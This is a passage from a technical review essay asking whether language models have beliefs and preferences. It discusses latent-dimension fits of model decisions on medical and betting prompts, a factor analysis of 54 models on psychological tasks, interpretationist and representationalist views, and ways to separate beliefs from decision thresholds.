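The fit predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems across three subject areas and eight model settings. The attribute that the language model named as most important matched the most important attribute in the fit only 61.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of answers.

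The difference between 80.4% and 61.0% overstates how badly the models explain themselves. Freedman and Toni define the fitted attribute relative to the choice that the fit predicts, even when the language model chooses the other option. In those 19.6% of cases, the fitted attribute favours the predicted option and the named attribute presumably favours the chosen one, so they can't match. If so, the two attributes agree in $61.0/80.4$, or about 76%, of the remaining cases. Some of the other mismatches may be near-ties, in which a small error in the weights changes which attribute ranks first.

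In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the four medical settings in which they had earlier tested models' stated beliefs. They combined each model's stated probabilities with its diagnoses to estimate how heavily it penalises a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision. Many of the models were fairly consistent, but all of them struggled to report the penalties that best explained their decisions or to adopt new ones given in the prompt.

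Exaggerated probabilities would distort both these estimates and Smolin and Wilder's thresholds. Leaving deferral aside, a model that starts to diagnose illness at a probability of 20%, but reports that probability as 33%, would seem to treat a missed illness as twice as bad as a false alarm when it actually treats it as four times as bad. Yamin and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they asked for probabilities in other ways.

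### Wagers that follow the label

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested 54 models with publicly available weights on text versions of thirteen psychological tasks. One task provides a simple example of a response habit that resembles a preference. In it, the model decides whether a string of letters fits a grammar, then bets one or two sweets on its answer. Thirty-seven models always made the same bet, and 29 of these always bet low. Gemma 3 27B bet low every time, although it was right 86.7% of the time.

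This apparent extreme caution was mostly a preference for a particular label. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. Only seven usually changed letters to keep choosing the same amount.

### One factor across 54 models

Hou and colleagues also asked how many dimensions describe the differences between models. They gave each model one score per task and computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most across models. It accounted for 39% of the variance. The models ranged from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and the component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

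General capability can produce such a factor even if the tasks have no mechanism in common. Suppose that a model's score on each task is the sum of its general capability $g$ and an independent skill $s$ specific to that task. Two tasks then have a correlation of

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)+\operatorname{Var}(s)},$$

and the first component of $n$ tasks accounts for a share of $\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$ of the variance. With thirteen tasks, a correlation of just 0.34 gives 39%. Larger models usually have more training behind them too, and this could improve memory, self-control and reasoning about other people separately. The scores would still rise together.

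The size of the factor also depends on which models the researchers include. If all the models had the same general capability, $\rho$ would be zero and the first component's share would fall to about 8% in a very large sample. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of model size from every task, the share fell from 39% to 27%, so size explains part of the factor. The rest could reflect differences in training or in how well models follow instructions.

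Even the number of dimensions depends on the scoring. A standard comparison with randomly shuffled scores kept two dimensions for the thirteen task scores. The second was unstable when the researchers changed which model families were in the sample, and adding it did not reliably improve predictions. The same procedure kept only one dimension for twelve "key endpoints", which were chosen to compare models with people. Some of these endpoints are differences, such as accuracy in repeating digits forwards minus accuracy in repeating them backwards.

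### Looking for separate abilities

The thirteen tasks come from five areas of psychology: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and judging one's own knowledge. If language models had a separate ability for each area, a model's scores on some memory tasks should help predict its score on a new one, even after controlling for the general factor.

Hou and colleagues tested whether adding other tasks from the same area improves predictions, leaving out one model family at a time. Adding these tasks reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. Of all 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well. With the twelve key endpoints, using the areas made predictions 2.0% worse, with an interval from 5.1% worse to 0.5% better.

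To find out what this test could detect, the researchers simulated 100 sets of scores in which the groups of tasks were about as distinct as in a sample of 345 people. In that sample, the average correlation between tasks from the same area was 0.16 higher than between tasks from different areas. In 97 simulations, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the true one, but the interval for the reduction in error excluded zero in only 26 simulations.

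An interval that includes zero is therefore weak evidence against separate abilities, because it would occur about three times in four even if the groups were as distinct as they were in people. The comparison with random groupings is more informative. In simulations with groups that distinct, the figure exceeded 5% in only three of 100 runs, and the real figure was 14.6%. This is evidence against groups as distinct as the human ones, but the test could easily have missed weaker groups.

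The researchers added the simulation after seeing their results, and it covers the thirteen task scores, not the twelve endpoints. The test may well be less sensitive for the endpoints, since differences between scores tend to be noisy. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, for example, the reliability of their difference is only

$$\frac{0.9-0.8}{1-0.8}=0.5.$$

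## What the results support about beliefs and preferences

A latent dimension is part of a statistical model of some answers. Whether we should call it a belief depends on what we think a belief is. Smolin and Wilder start from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires predict its actions well enough on the assumption that it is rational. They take this formulation from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Daniel Dennett's related view, as Wilder summarises it, also requires the system to believe roughly what it ought to, given its information, abilities and purposes.

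Together with the null result, interpretationism gives an argument that capable language models have beliefs:

1. A system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a rational agent with that belief.
2. We can predict a capable model's answers about a case well from one number, using response curves that never reverse direction.
3. A second number or more flexible curves bring no detectable improvement.
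4. We therefore lose little by describing the model as having a degree of belief about the case.

Smolin and Wilder are more cautious. They call belief a useful abstraction for predicting capable models, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

The null result gives this argument only limited support. With about 100 test cases per comparison, the tests could have missed a small improvement. Both richer models also include the one-number model as a special case, so comparing them with it can show that one number is enough, but not that the number is a belief.

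### Good predictions without beliefs

A heating controller with one temperature sensor might display the temperature, turn on the boiler when the room is cold and sound an alarm when the pipes could freeze. One number predicts all three outputs almost perfectly, through monotone curves, and adding a second would not improve the predictions. The controller meets these standards better than any language model does. We could say that it believes the room is cold, but little of what we expect from a believer would follow.

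Capable language models differ from the controller in the range of tasks they handle. A curve fitted to decisions about patients and werewolves also predicted bets on survey experiments. The transfer tests are therefore stronger evidence for using the word "belief" than the null result is.

The transfer tests also come closer to testing rationality. In the main analysis, each prompt's threshold can take any value. A model that accepted a 2:1 bet above 30% but a 19:1 bet only above 80% would fit perfectly, although it should accept the longer odds at a lower probability. The shared curve in the transfer tests rules this out because its threshold has to fall as the odds lengthen. Only the most capable models did well on these tests, so we have good evidence of the rational agent in the interpretationist definition only for those models.

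It is also unclear how high $R^2$ must be for the belief description to count as adequate. An $R^2$ of 60% to 90% leaves 10% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of this comes from the randomness of sampling at temperature 1, which no description of the model's beliefs could predict. Smolin and Wilder could measure that part by giving a model the same prompt about the same patient many times. If randomness accounts for nearly all of the unexplained variance, the belief description misses almost nothing, but if it accounts for only a third, the description misses a good deal, even though the two richer models miss it too.

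Some philosophers reject the interpretationist starting point. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a "Representationalist" approach, in which researchers look inside the model for states that could constitute its beliefs and desires, and treat accurate prediction as at most a sign that such states exist. Smolin and Wilder leave this question open.

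### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that we can find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. One reason is that the usual ways of eliciting a person's beliefs depend on payment. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who announces a probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. If the person's real degree of belief is $p$, the expected payment is

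$$p\big[1-(1-x)^2\big]+(1-p)\big[1-x^2\big].$$

The expected payment has slope $2(p-x)$ in $x$, so the person earns most on average by announcing $x=p$. A language model cannot collect the money, and Herrmann and Levinstein see no clear reason to think it would want any.

Smolin and Wilder's kidney prompts partly avoid this problem, because they ask whether the model would *recommend* accepting a bet. The model can answer well by giving advice that suits the stated payoffs, without wanting the points itself. But this makes the thresholds harder to interpret as the model's own preferences, since a cautious recommendation may reflect what the model predicts a user would want.

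Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model and set four standards that an internal state should meet, each to some degree. The last column of the table shows the closest evidence from Smolin and Wilder's behavioural study.

| Standard | What the internal state should do | Closest behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | None, since the fit ignores the true answers |
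| Coherence | Agree across rewordings, negations and combinations such as "A and B" | Agreement across three framings of one decision |
| Uniformity | Represent truth in the same way in every subject | One curve shared by three domains |
| Use | Help determine what the model outputs | None, since the analyst computes $z$ from the outputs |

None of the kidney prompts asks for the probability that the patient is healthy or offers a bet on his health. Adding such prompts would be an easy way to fill the gap in the test of coherence. A model with $z=0.2$ for kidney disease should act as if the chance that he is free of it were 80%. Bets on the patient's health would also help separate beliefs from a leaning towards option A, which is the action that suits a sick patient in all thirteen kidney decisions. A fixed leaning only changes the intercepts. The two multiple-choice reports list the lowest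 risk as option A, which gives some protection against a leaning that varies from patient to patient, but the bets would give more.

Negations have exposed false findings before. Azaria and Mitchell trained *probes*, small separate models that read a language model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had presumably learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. A latent value inferred from sixteen similar prompts could also be tracking something that only correlates with a belief.

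*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies the four standards to model internals. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, though coherence was only moderate. Pushing their activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence about use that a behavioural study can't supply. To connect the two approaches, an experimenter could push the activations of Gemma 3 12B along such a direction while it answers the sixteen prompts. If the direction carries the belief, a single change in $z$ should account for the changes in all sixteen answers.

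### Whether the word "belief" misleads

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that researchers rely too much on human terms and the assumptions behind them. They found that, among abstracts that mention language models, the share with at least one anthropomorphic sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. They warn that researchers who study deception may read intentions into a model's outputs and treat its behaviour in one context as a lasting trait.

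They also offer an alternative from Shanahan and colleagues, that language models play roles. On this account, a model that answers the kidney prompts is playing a competent clinician. A well-written clinician has consistent beliefs, so this account and the belief account both predict one latent dimension, and Smolin and Wilder's data can't distinguish them. Having the model answer first as a nervous junior doctor and then as a relaxed senior one might. If only the thresholds change, both characters draw on the same estimate of risk, which we can reasonably attribute to the model. If the stated probabilities also change and the decisions follow them, the estimate seems to belong to the character.

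Ibrahim and Cheng recommend keeping human terms and using both kinds of description. A reader's comment on the blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) similarly suggests that researchers could explain that words like "beliefs" come with methods developed for people and have a different sense when applied to language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more permissive about beliefs and desires, but is more cautious about consciousness.

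The choice of word doesn't change the forecasts, but it can change what we infer from them. Someone who reads that a model believes a patient is ill may expect the belief to last through a long conversation and influence the model's plans, but the sixteen prompts don't test whether it does either.

### A fact about the patient or about the model

The latent value $z$ might just describe the patient. Anyone who knows that older people and people with diabetes are more likely to have kidney disease will rank the patients in a similar order. If a risk calculator predicted a model's decisions as well as $z$ does, we would have little reason to say that $z$ measured anything specific to that model.

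Transfer between domains doesn't settle this. An analyst with a good outside estimate for each case could predict a capable model's decisions in any framing by comparing the estimate with the threshold in the prompt, without seeing any of the model's other answers.

A direct comparison would help. Let $\ell_i$ be the log odds of the model's latent value for patient $i$, and let $s_i$ be the log odds from an outside risk score. We can write

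$$\ell_i=a+b\,s_i+e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the part of the latent value that the score does not explain. An analyst could estimate $e_i$ from eight of the sixteen outputs, estimate it again from the other eight, and check whether the two estimates are correlated across patients. If they are not, the outputs share nothing that the score leaves out.

A correlation would still leave some doubt, because the risk score might leave out a relevant detail such as the patient's salt intake. A second language model makes a better comparison because it is given the same profile. Smolin and Wilder already have the data for this, because all nine of their models answered the same prompts about mostly the same cases. Suppose GPT-5.6 Terra puts one patient's risk at 8% and declines the 9:1 bet, while DeepSeek V3.2 puts it at 25% and accepts. If each model's own latent value predicts its decisions better than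 the other model's does, the latent values contain something specific to each model.

A close match with the risk score would not refute the belief account either. A well-informed doctor's beliefs would match it too, and on Dennett's view a believer should mostly believe what the evidence supports. But attributing a belief is most useful for prediction when the belief is wrong, because we would then predict wrongly from the facts alone. Games in which a model is confident that an innocent player is a werewolf would therefore be more informative than cases where a patient's risk is obvious.

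### Whose belief the number measures

Part of the answer to this objection comes from the experiment in which Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times. Each model gave 750 probabilities per domain, and about half the variance within a case came from differences between pieces of reasoning. Statisticians call this share the *intraclass correlation*:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

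If a model's answers about one patient have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and half of their variance comes from differences between pieces of reasoning, then the average answers after different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of about seven points. The answers after any one piece also vary around their own average with a standard deviation of about seven points.

In the follow-up with all sixteen prompts, known answers generally predicted the other answers better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces of reasoning about the same case. The patient is the same either way, so his characteristics can't explain the difference. At least part of the latent value therefore describes the state of a particular conversation.

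Some of that state may be plain text. The model may write "roughly 15%" in its reasoning even if nobody asks for a number, and it can then reuse that figure in every later answer. An experimenter could delete such phrases before asking the sixteen questions and see how much of the advantage remains.

Known answers that followed different reasoning usually still predicted fairly well. So the model as a whole has something like a belief, which each conversation modifies. Wilder raises a third possibility, that the model is a platform able to simulate several agents with different beliefs. In that case, disagreement between two personas would not show that either is incoherent.

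Anyone who wants to measure a belief has to decide which of these is the target. Averaging $m$ answers that follow one piece of reasoning leaves a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\text{ICC}+\frac{1-\text{ICC}}{m}\right)$$

around the model's overall average for the case, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer. With an ICC of 0.5 and five answers, this is $0.6\sigma^2$. Five answers from five separate conversations leave only $0.2\sigma^2$. To find out what the model generally thinks about a patient, we should therefore start new conversations. To predict what an agent in the middle of a task will do next, we should ask within that task. In the main analysis each answer follows its own reasoning, so $z$ there is closer to the general belief.

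### One factor without one cause

Each conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the sixteen answers in the main analysis can't come from one estimate that the model formed and stored. The answers share the patient's profile and the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. If we call $z$ a belief, we mean that the model tends to reach similar estimates on separate occasions.

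The separate occasions need not have even an estimate in common. Psychologists met the same difficulty with intelligence. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson challenged Charles Spearman's inference from correlated test scores to a single general factor, by showing that many independent causes can produce the same pattern. A later version of his idea is easy to apply here. Suppose that a patient's profile triggers a large number of small, independent considerations, and that prompt $j$ draws on a random share $p_j$ of them and adds them up. Two prompts then have a share $p_ip_j$ of the considerations in common, so the correlation between their answers is about

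$$\frac{p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}}=\sqrt{p_i\,p_j}.$$

A single factor would produce exactly this result if its correlation with prompt $j$ were $\sqrt{p_j}$. If four prompts draw on 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the considerations, the factor correlations appear to be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These are the values from the earlier example of Spearman's tetrad condition, and they satisfy it perfectly even though no single quantity inside the system corresponds to the factor.

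Van der Maas and colleagues described another route in 2006, in which abilities that start out independent help one another develop. A similar process could take place within one conversation about Werewolf. Suspicion of Jamie makes her remarks sound evasive, and her evasive remarks increase the suspicion. Let the two judgements be $x=my+\epsilon_1$ and $y=mx+\epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are independent and have equal variance. Solving the two equations gives a correlation of

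$$\frac{2m}{1+m^2},$$

which is 0.8 when $m$ is 0.5. An analyst would see a strong common factor, although the two judgements only influence each other.

This is not a problem for an interpretationist, who attributes a belief based on how well it predicts behaviour, whatever produces the pattern. It matters to someone who wants to find the belief in the activations and change it. To test whether one estimate lies behind the sixteen answers, an experimenter could add a fact to the profile, for example that the patient's brother has kidney disease, and compare the answers before and after. If there is one estimate, the change in the stated probability should predict the changes in all the decisions. If each prompt draws on its own selection of considerations, some answers should change a lot and others hardly at all.

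### Simple answers from complicated internals

Two lines of research measure how many dimensions a language model needs internally or across all its outputs. Both quantities differ from the latent dimension of its decisions, so a one-number account of its choices could be correct even though the model computes with thousands of numbers at every step.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a large table of a model's next-token logits. Each row corresponds to an opening text, and each column to a possible continuation paired with a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit relative to the average over all tokens. The *rank* of the table is the smallest number of rows from which we can build every other row by adding and scaling. If the rank is $d$, $d$ numbers summarise everything about the opening text that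 affects what follows.

The logistic model of Smolin and Wilder makes a similar claim about a much smaller table. If the rows are patients, the columns are yes-or-no prompts and the entries are the log odds of a yes, then

$$L_{ij}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ell_i=\begin{pmatrix}1&\ell_i\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_j\\ \beta_j\end{pmatrix},$$

so the table has a rank of at most 2. The two-dimensional model allows a rank of 3. The connection is loose, because Smolin and Wilder's models reason before they answer, and the log odds are therefore averages over many possible texts.

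For the full range of text, the rank is much higher. Golowich and colleagues approximated tables for OLMo 7B with ranks from 5 to 500, and the error kept falling as the rank rose, with no clear cutoff. In Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, the error for a smaller OLMo model was roughly proportional to the rank to the power of −0.1. If that trend continued, halving the error would require about 1,024 times the rank. The same paper describes learning a simplified version of a small story-writing model. With 4,000 dimensions, the learned version produced sentences like "he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

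These results are consistent with a rank of 2 for the kidney table. A high-rank table can contain a small low-rank block, and decisions about one disease are a tiny part of what a model can write.

A low rank doesn't imply a simple mechanism. Golowich and colleagues note that a model of rank 2 can represent *noisy parity*, a problem in which the answer depends on whether a hidden selection of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, and a fraction of the answers are wrong. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can learn this rule from examples. The two numbers that describe a text in a rank-2 model can therefore depend on the text in a very complicated way.

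In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models with publicly available weights and recorded each layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. They then estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of these activations, which is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate them as points, even if the points lie on a curved surface. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, although the activations had 768 to 4,096 components. In many models the dimension rose through the early layers, peaked close to the layer at which the correct answer became readable, and then fell. They describe this link as correlational and note that the estimates are noisy.

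Rank and intrinsic dimension can differ considerably. If each patient has one number $z$ and a table lists $z$, $z^2$ and $z^3$, its rank is 3, because no column is a weighted sum of the others. But the rows are points on a single curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. For the same reason, one latent value with nonlinear response curves can produce a table of log odds with a rank well above 2.

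We can't infer from either measure how many quantities affect a decision. The kidney profile has twelve fields, from age to salt intake, and the activations may encode all of them, even though the decisions could depend on only one combination of them. So finding 37 dimensions in the activations would be compatible with finding only one in the choices.

The mechanism's complexity is a better reason to doubt that the one-number description will hold in unfamiliar conditions. A complicated mechanism may behave simply for 500 ordinary survey patients but differently for a patient with a rare genetic disease or contradictory test results. Smolin and Wilder changed the framing and the subject in their transfer tests, but they did not single out unusual cases within a subject.

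### Separating a preference from a belief

Suppose a model recommends screening a patient. It may assign him a 60% chance of kidney disease and recommend screening above 50%, or assign him a 30% chance and recommend it above 20%. The decision is the same, but in the second case the model gives much more weight to avoiding a missed diagnosis.

More decisions of the same kind don't help, because we can shift every patient's log odds by a constant $c$ and change the intercept to compensate:

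$$\alpha+\beta\,\ell_i=(\alpha-\beta c)+\beta(\ell_i+c).$$

Every choice probability stays the same, while the apparent beliefs and threshold change. To separate beliefs from the threshold, we need an *anchor* for the scale, such as the stated probability that Smolin and Wilder use. Their thresholds are therefore only as trustworthy as the probabilities the model states, but errors in the scale don't affect how well $z$ ranks the patients.

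A measure of belief that doesn't depend on the model's own numbers would be a useful check. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how to find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if one happens and a dollar if the other does. With a language model, one of the events could be drawing a red ball from an urn with a known share of red balls. The experimenter would vary that share and ask the model which bet to recommend. Both bets have the same prize, so its value cancels out, and the share at which the model switches measures the probability it assigns to the other event. People often prefer bets with known odds, though, and a model trained on human text may have picked up this habit, which would complicate the measurement.

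Even if we know the belief, a threshold can have several explanations. Suppose the fitted threshold for the 2:1 bet is 45% instead of 33.3%. The table shows three possible causes and the thresholds each would produce at other odds.

| Odds | Break-even | Losses count 1.64 times as much as gains | Stated odds are 1.64 times too high | Reluctance to bet, worth 0.35 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 33.3% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
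| 4:1 | 20.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 27.0% |
| 9:1 | 10.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 13.5% |
| 19:1 | 5.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Loss aversion and exaggerated probabilities give identical thresholds at all betting odds. If a loss counts $\lambda$ times as much as a gain, a bet at $r$ to 1 breaks even when the odds of disease are $\lambda/r$ instead of $1/r$. Overstating the odds of disease by a factor of $\lambda$ changes the fitted threshold by the same amount. We can distinguish the two only by using other framings, because exaggeration would raise the thresholds there too. The fixed reluctance to bet gives thresholds within two percentage points of these, a difference that would be hard to detect with a hundred test cases.

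Preferences need more evidence than beliefs in this design. All sixteen outputs help determine a patient's latent value, but a preference has to be inferred from the intercepts and slopes of particular prompts. We can interpret these only after fixing the probability scale and ruling out other motives, and even then they give only a ratio. A threshold of 20% implies that the model treats missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one, but it doesn't show how strongly the model prefers to avoid either error.

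Interventions inside the model may eventually help separate beliefs from preferences. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen found a "risk axis" in the activations of several models that reliably ordered their choices between lotteries. Pushing a model along this axis towards risk seeking also made it more patient about future rewards, which suggests that "risk" may be too narrow a name for the axis. The effect on how selfishly the model divided money was weak and varied between models. If the axis affects only attitudes to risk, pushing a model along it during Smolin and Wilder's prompts should change the thresholds for bets but not the stated probabilities. If the probabilities also changed, we could no longer treat the axis as a pure preference.

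### What a different number of dimensions would mean

A second dimension would count against Smolin and Wilder's account but not necessarily against the models having beliefs, because it could measure another belief. For example, a rational doctor's decision to screen a patient may depend on two beliefs, one about how likely the patient is to be ill and one about how likely he is to turn up for the test.

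What the second number measured would matter more than its existence, and an analyst could investigate this by comparing it with features of the cases. If it varied with the patient's chance of attending, it would fit easily with describing the model as a rational agent. If it varied with the length of the profile or the order of its fields, no sensible belief or goal would explain it, and the case that the model has beliefs would be weaker. The same applies to the multiple orderings in pairwise choices, which might reflect several coherent sets of values or only several kinds of confusion.

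A single dimension also does not establish that a model has a belief about the question. A model might respond only to how alarming a patient's profile sounds. It would state higher probabilities of disease for patients with alarming profiles, recommend screening them and accept bets that they have the disease. One number would predict all three kinds of response, the curves would be monotone and a second dimension would add nothing. In a sample where the patients with alarming profiles are usually the sick ones, that number would even correlate with who has the disease.

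An experimenter could detect such a model by varying alarm and risk separately, for example by adding to some profiles that the patient's house was recently burgled. If all sixteen answers moved together in response, a one-dimensional latent value would still fit them as well as before, but it would be a poor candidate for a belief about kidney disease.
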